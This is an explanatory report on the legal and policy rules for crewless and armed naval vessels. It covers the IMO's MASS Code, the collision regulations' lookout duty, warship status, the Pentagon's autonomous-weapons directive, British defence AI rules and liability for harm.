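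The Navy ordered its 30 vessels before its sailors had used the winning designs for long, which limits how much the designs can change. It could still assign the first one or two vessels from each builder to a squadron, let sailors use them for several months and apply what they learn to the rest of that builder's ten. Software would be easy to change at that stage and deck equipment fairly easy, but a larger fuel tank or a different hull would probably have to wait for the next order.

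## The rules for crewless ships and for armed ones

The 30 vessels the US Navy ordered in September 2026 will cross the paths of merchant ships, and vessels like them may one day carry missiles. The IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, has a new safety code for autonomous merchant ships, and the Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons. Neither covers everything an armed crewless vessel might do.

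### A code that no ship has to follow yet

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The text is annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The committee invited governments to apply the code from 1 July 2026, when, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it "entered into force as a non-mandatory code". In practice, a ship has to comply only if its flag state, the country where it is registered, chooses to apply the code.

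The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Until the binding version is in place, governments are to gather experience with the voluntary code. The working group ran out of time to discuss how, so the committee will return to the question in December 2026. Ships can therefore sail under the code before anyone has agreed what their owners should report about near misses or takeovers.

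### A master who may be ashore

Under the code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times, however much the software does. The master may work from the operations centre. Several people can take turns as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master must also approve the voyage plan and any change to it.

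The master should be aboard whenever anyone else is, which is awkward for a ship that is usually empty. If two technicians board at sea to repair a pump, the master has to join them or hand command to someone who does. Read literally, the rule would also apply when a crewless ship picks up shipwrecked people. But under another chapter, those people are expected to talk to the operations centre, so the drafters probably did not intend this.

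Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those in STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training. They also need extra training in remote operation, familiarity with each ship they are assigned to, and emergency drills. As written, these requirements are stricter than those for the US Navy's Robotics Warfare Specialist rating, which a sailor can enter after working mainly with unmanned aircraft. But the code sets no minimum simulator hours or pass mark. The IMO plans to issue training guidance while governments gather experience, and to write binding standards later.

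A flag state may also count work in an operations centre as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. This will help centres keep experienced staff. But an officer could then stay certified for years without going to sea, and Porathe feared that operators who stayed ashore would lose the skills they need in an emergency.

Under the most demanding provision, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without endangering the task, and the system must give them "ample time" to understand the situation. The code does not define "ample time" in seconds. Given the takeover times expected from the inland-vessel experiments, a ship whose software alerts the operator 20 seconds before a collision would have difficulty meeting this standard. A flag state could set a minimum time by testing operators on the console they will use.

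### What the operations centre must be able to do

The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators must be able to see whether the link is working and which systems they can control. Only one location at a time may control a ship, and displays in the centre and aboard must show which one has control. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the software it overrides.

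Each ship also has an operational envelope, the conditions in which it may sail. The envelope might set a maximum wave height or limit the number of ships within six nautical miles. A ship that leaves its envelope must enter a fallback state, a safe condition that its designers have defined and tested in advance. A failure at the operations centre must not leave the ship in danger.

These provisions would have covered only part of what went wrong off California in June 2025, when a stray command started the engine of a boat under tow. Limiting control to one location would block commands from a second console, but not a mistaken command from the console in control. The code also requires a way to prevent remote or automatic starts while authorised people are working on machinery aboard, but the towed boat had nobody aboard. For tows, the code requires only that operators have enough information,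 oversight and control to work safely. It does not explicitly require anyone to disable the engine.

The code does not limit how many ships one operator may supervise. Each ship has its own document listing the people it needs, and a centre with several ships must have a watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved approves. If a centre approved for one ship adds another, the flag state may have to review the original approval. This review is sensible, but its value depends on the evidence the flag state asks for. For example, the flag state could ask the owner to repeat the Trondheim comparison between supervising one vessel and supervising three, using its own operators.

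Simulation can provide some of the evidence for approval, including for an assurance case, but under the code it cannot replace full-scale tests. Major software changes can require another survey.

### How far the code reaches a warship

The MASS Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. SOLAS, the IMO's main safety convention, also generally exempts warships. Small naval boats such as the GARC would be outside the code anyway, because it is meant mainly for cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), though the committee invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable.

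The collision regulations have no such exemption, although a government may make special rules for its warships' extra lights and signals. A navy can therefore ignore the code's chapter on operations centres, but its unmanned vessels still have to keep a lookout and give way.

Whether such a vessel counts as a warship is less clear. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries the external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Operators ashore could count as that crew, since they do its work under the same discipline. But a government challenging a vessel's status could argue that when states concluded the convention in 1982, "manned" meant having people aboard.

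A crewless vessel does not have to be a warship to be immune from other countries' jurisdiction on the high seas, because other state-owned ships on non-commercial government service are immune too. That immunity still depends on other states respecting it. In 2022 Iranian forces twice took hold of small unmanned sailing vessels that the US Navy was using in the region, and released them after American ships and aircraft responded. Iran presented the vessels as a hazard to shipping, and the absence of a crew who could object makes it easier to describe a vessel as abandoned.

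Whether a vessel counts as a warship matters more in wartime, because by tradition only warships may attack or capture other ships at sea. An explosive boat that destroys itself against its target is perhaps best treated as a weapon, like a slow torpedo, and what matters then is who launched it. A vessel that patrols for a month, fires missiles and returns is much more like a ship. A navy can strengthen its case that such a vessel is a warship by marking it clearly and naming the officer who commands it.

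### Who is keeping the lookout?

Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by "all available means". Suppose one operator ashore supervises two naval vessels and spends five minutes dealing with an engine failure on one of them. The other continues at 10 knots. Its cameras and radar are connected to software that can detect traffic and give way, but nobody is looking at the pictures. A fishing boat is coming towards it at 10 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by 1.7 nautical miles in those five minutes.

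On one reading of Rule 5, the unwatched vessel is keeping a proper lookout, because the rule places the duty on the vessel and does not mention a person. Cameras can provide sight, microphones can provide hearing, and software can assess the risk without getting tired or distracted. The MASS Code supports this reading by allowing an autonomous system to maintain situational awareness and avoid collisions. But the owner would have to prove that the system notices what a competent lookout would, including an unlit kayak, a distress flare and a foghorn. Detecting a foghorn requires microphones, so a vessel without them would fail however good its cameras were.

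On the other reading, a lookout has to be a person. When governments agreed the rule in 1972, sight and hearing meant human senses, and radar was an additional aid. Assessing a situation can also require judgement. A seafarer who sees a crew hauling in a net knows that the boat may be unable to turn, while software may detect only a slow contact. The MASS Code supports this reading, since it requires an effective watch and operators who are always ready to take over. It lets a flag state treat the operations centre as part of the ship's bridge, although the IMO's committee heard an objection that nobody yet has enough experience of such centres to decide this. Where a flag state does treat the centre that way, it is hard to see how an unstaffed workstation could count as a watch.

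The code requires autonomous ships to obey the collision regulations and gives them no privileges over other ships. It does not explain what Rule 5 means for them, so the dispute remains open.

The choice between the readings would determine how many people a navy needs. If one operator supervises two vessels and each needs five minutes of attention an hour, each will go unwatched for two hours a day while the operator attends to the other. With three vessels, each will go unwatched for four hours. If a lookout has to be a person, these gaps breach the rule every day even when nothing goes wrong, and one operator can supervise a second vessel only if a colleague can take over the watch.

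"All available means" is a problem for the owner on either reading, because the camera pictures were available at the console and the owner chose to have only one person there to look at them. After a collision, a court might well ask why. Until testing shows that the software detects objects at least as well as a lookout, it is safer to have a spare operator who can take over the unwatched vessel, or to have that vessel slow down and keep further from traffic until somebody is watching it again.

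### The Pentagon's directive

Collision rules do not determine when a vessel may fire. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in 2012, partly covers that question. As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Pentagon may already have replaced its 2023 rules. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, and in late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Anyone applying the 2023 rules to a real vessel should check that they are still in force.

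The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those on remotely operated platforms. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in advance, by deciding where a weapon will operate, for how long and against what, so a person does not have to approve every shot. The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon apply one standard to very different weapons, but it makes a violation hard to prove.

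The testing requirements are more definite. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2012 version already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. These requirements go well beyond what the Navy has described for its 2026 sea trials, which concerned navigation and endurance rather than weapons.

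Operators must have displays they can easily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and how to use it, and review that training periodically. Like the MASS Code, the directive does not set training hours or pass marks. Commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

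The 2023 revision added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review and set up a working group to help officials through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### Three versions of an armed boat

The directive treats the same hull and missile very differently depending on who chooses the target:

| Version | How it works | Category | Senior review |
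|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person steers, aims and fires | Remotely operated platform | No |
| Approval | Software steers and proposes targets; a person approves each shot | Semi-autonomous | No, if two conditions are met |
| Self-targeting | Software selects and attacks targets | Autonomous | Usually, before development and again before use |

An armed boat is semi-autonomous if a person selects its targets, even if it can cross an ocean by itself, find ships, rank them and suggest when to fire. It is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it can select and attack targets alone, and if it cannot choose new targets when it loses its communications link. A boat with a self-targeting mode is an autonomous weapon, even if the Navy never intends to switch that mode on.

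A self-targeting boat normally needs review and approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and from senior civilian officials responsible for policy and for research or acquisition. The main exception at sea, for defensive use, allows software to select and attack equipment that threatens a deployed unmanned vessel without this review, provided an operator can intervene. A boat that shoots down incoming drones could qualify, but it would need review before it could hunt patrol ships. A crewed speedboat making an attack is a harder case because it is equipment with people inside. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

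The categories work less well when targeting is spread over several systems. One program might find a ship in satellite images, another might assign a boat to attack it, and an operator might see only the final request. The boat by itself is semi-autonomous. CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from detection to attack, as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security favours tightening the existing definitions and warns that people routinely confuse the categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when weapons are deployed.

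### A missile-armed T-38 and Ukraine's sea drones

In October 2023, during an exercise called Digital Talon off the Arabian Peninsula, the US Navy fired small guided missiles at a target boat from a T-38, the type of boat that later made the eight-day run offshore. The Navy reported a direct hit each time. Crewed ships and unmanned craft worked together to find targets, while a person at an operations centre in Bahrain decided when to attack. The exercise shows that a distant operator can make that decision when the link works and the target is expendable. The Navy did not publicise how long each decision took or how it had trained the people who made them.

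The boats Ukraine uses in the war are mainly remote-controlled. An operator steers by video over a satellite link, often at night and under fire. At 40 knots a boat covers about 21 metres during a one-second delay, several times its own length, so the operator has to steer for where the target will be. An operator who has only supervised software, approving its plans on a chart, would be poorly prepared for this. It takes many practice runs with delayed and broken video. Ukraine has good reason to keep the details of its training secret.

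Remote control also gives power to whoever runs the link. In 2022, Ukrainian boats heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol reportedly lost contact with their human operators and washed ashore because the Starlink satellite service was not active near Crimea. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, later confirmed that he had refused a request to activate it there.

### When approval is control

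The approval boat seems to offer a compromise, since software handles most tasks and a person makes the lethal decision. The value of that decision depends heavily on how long the person has to make it. If a speedboat approaches at 40 knots and the unmanned boat detects it one nautical mile away, it will arrive in 90 seconds. The software takes 20 seconds to classify it, and the link takes four seconds for the round trip. The missile cannot hit anything closer than 500 metres, a distance the speedboat reaches 24 seconds before it arrives. That leaves the operator 42 seconds to decide whether the people aboard are attackers or fishermen. If the unmanned boat detects the speedboat at half a nautical mile, the operator has no time to decide.

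A naval commander can argue that requiring approval in such cases will lose the boat. For more than four decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because sailors react too slowly. On this view, people exercise control when they choose the area, set the rules for firing and decide to switch the weapon on. The argument is strong for missiles over open water, where almost nothing else looks or moves like the target, but weaker for small boats near a coast, where fishing boats and attack boats can look alike.

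Lawyers tend to start with the duties that the law of war places on people. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. No treaty requires a person to approve each shot, so a weapon that selects its own targets is not automatically illegal. Approval alone does not make a shot legal either. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot make the judgements these duties require, whether or not an operator approves the shot.

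The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service reports that organisations have called for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Many campaigners object to letting a machine decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Better testing would matter to people worried mainly about errors, but it would not answer this objection.

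Jamming makes the disagreement harder to avoid. An approval boat that loses its link has three options. It can hold fire, which is safe for civilians but lets an enemy disarm it with a radio transmitter. It can continue attacking a target that the operator has already selected, which the directive permits, but a ship moving at 20 knots can travel 3.3 nautical miles in ten minutes, and the boat may find a different ship in the area. Or it can select a new target itself, which makes it a self-targeting boat. Effective jamming therefore gives navies a reason to build the weapons that humanitarian groups most want to restrict.

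A navy can use a simulator to measure whether requiring operators' approval prevents wrong attacks. It could give them 100 proposed attacks, 20 of them on the wrong target, with the time limits and picture quality they would have at sea. If they approve 19 of the 20 mistakes, the approval step adds delay but very little control. If they reject 18 of the mistakes and still approve nearly all the correct attacks, they are actually deciding which attacks go ahead. The navy should repeat the test with far fewer wrong targets, because operators may grow less careful when mistakes are rare.

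### The British alternative

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published its rules for dependable artificial intelligence in 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, so in the approval boat they would apply to the software that avoids collisions as well as the software that proposes targets. The American directive deals with the weapon. The British scope makes more sense for a vessel that spends far more time sailing than shooting.

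The British rules also require defence organisations to name a senior officer accountable for the responsible use of AI, and to consider risks from early planning until the system leaves service. Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording is almost as open to interpretation as "appropriate" in the American standard and does not establish whether 42 seconds is enough, although the British position sounds firmer.

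### Who answers for the harm

After a peacetime collision, the victim will usually seek compensation from the vessel's owner, and US law allows claims against the government for damage caused by its public vessels. The owner cannot avoid liability by blaming the software, because the collision regulations do not excuse owners, masters or crews who neglect a precaution that good seamanship requires. A navy could adopt the MASS Code's rule that exactly one person is responsible for a ship at any time, which would be especially useful when a shore centre, a warship and a supplier's technicians can all send commands to the same vessel.

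If an armed boat unlawfully sinks a trawler, the state operating it is responsible under international law, whether a person or software chose the target. Punishing an individual is harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An operator who honestly mistook the trawler for a patrol boat has probably committed no crime, and if the boat chose its own target, there may be no operator who made a mistake. A commander who sent the boat into a fishing ground, knowing that its software confused trawlers with patrol boats, would be much more exposed to prosecution. In the United States, a company that built equipment to government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about has a strong defence against claims for compensation.

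All of these cases depend on records. The MASS Code requires ships to keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the software's decisions as well as the operators'. That minimum may be too short for a naval vessel that stays at sea for five weeks. An explosive boat destroys its log when it hits the target, so investigators would have only the data it had sent ashore before the link failed.
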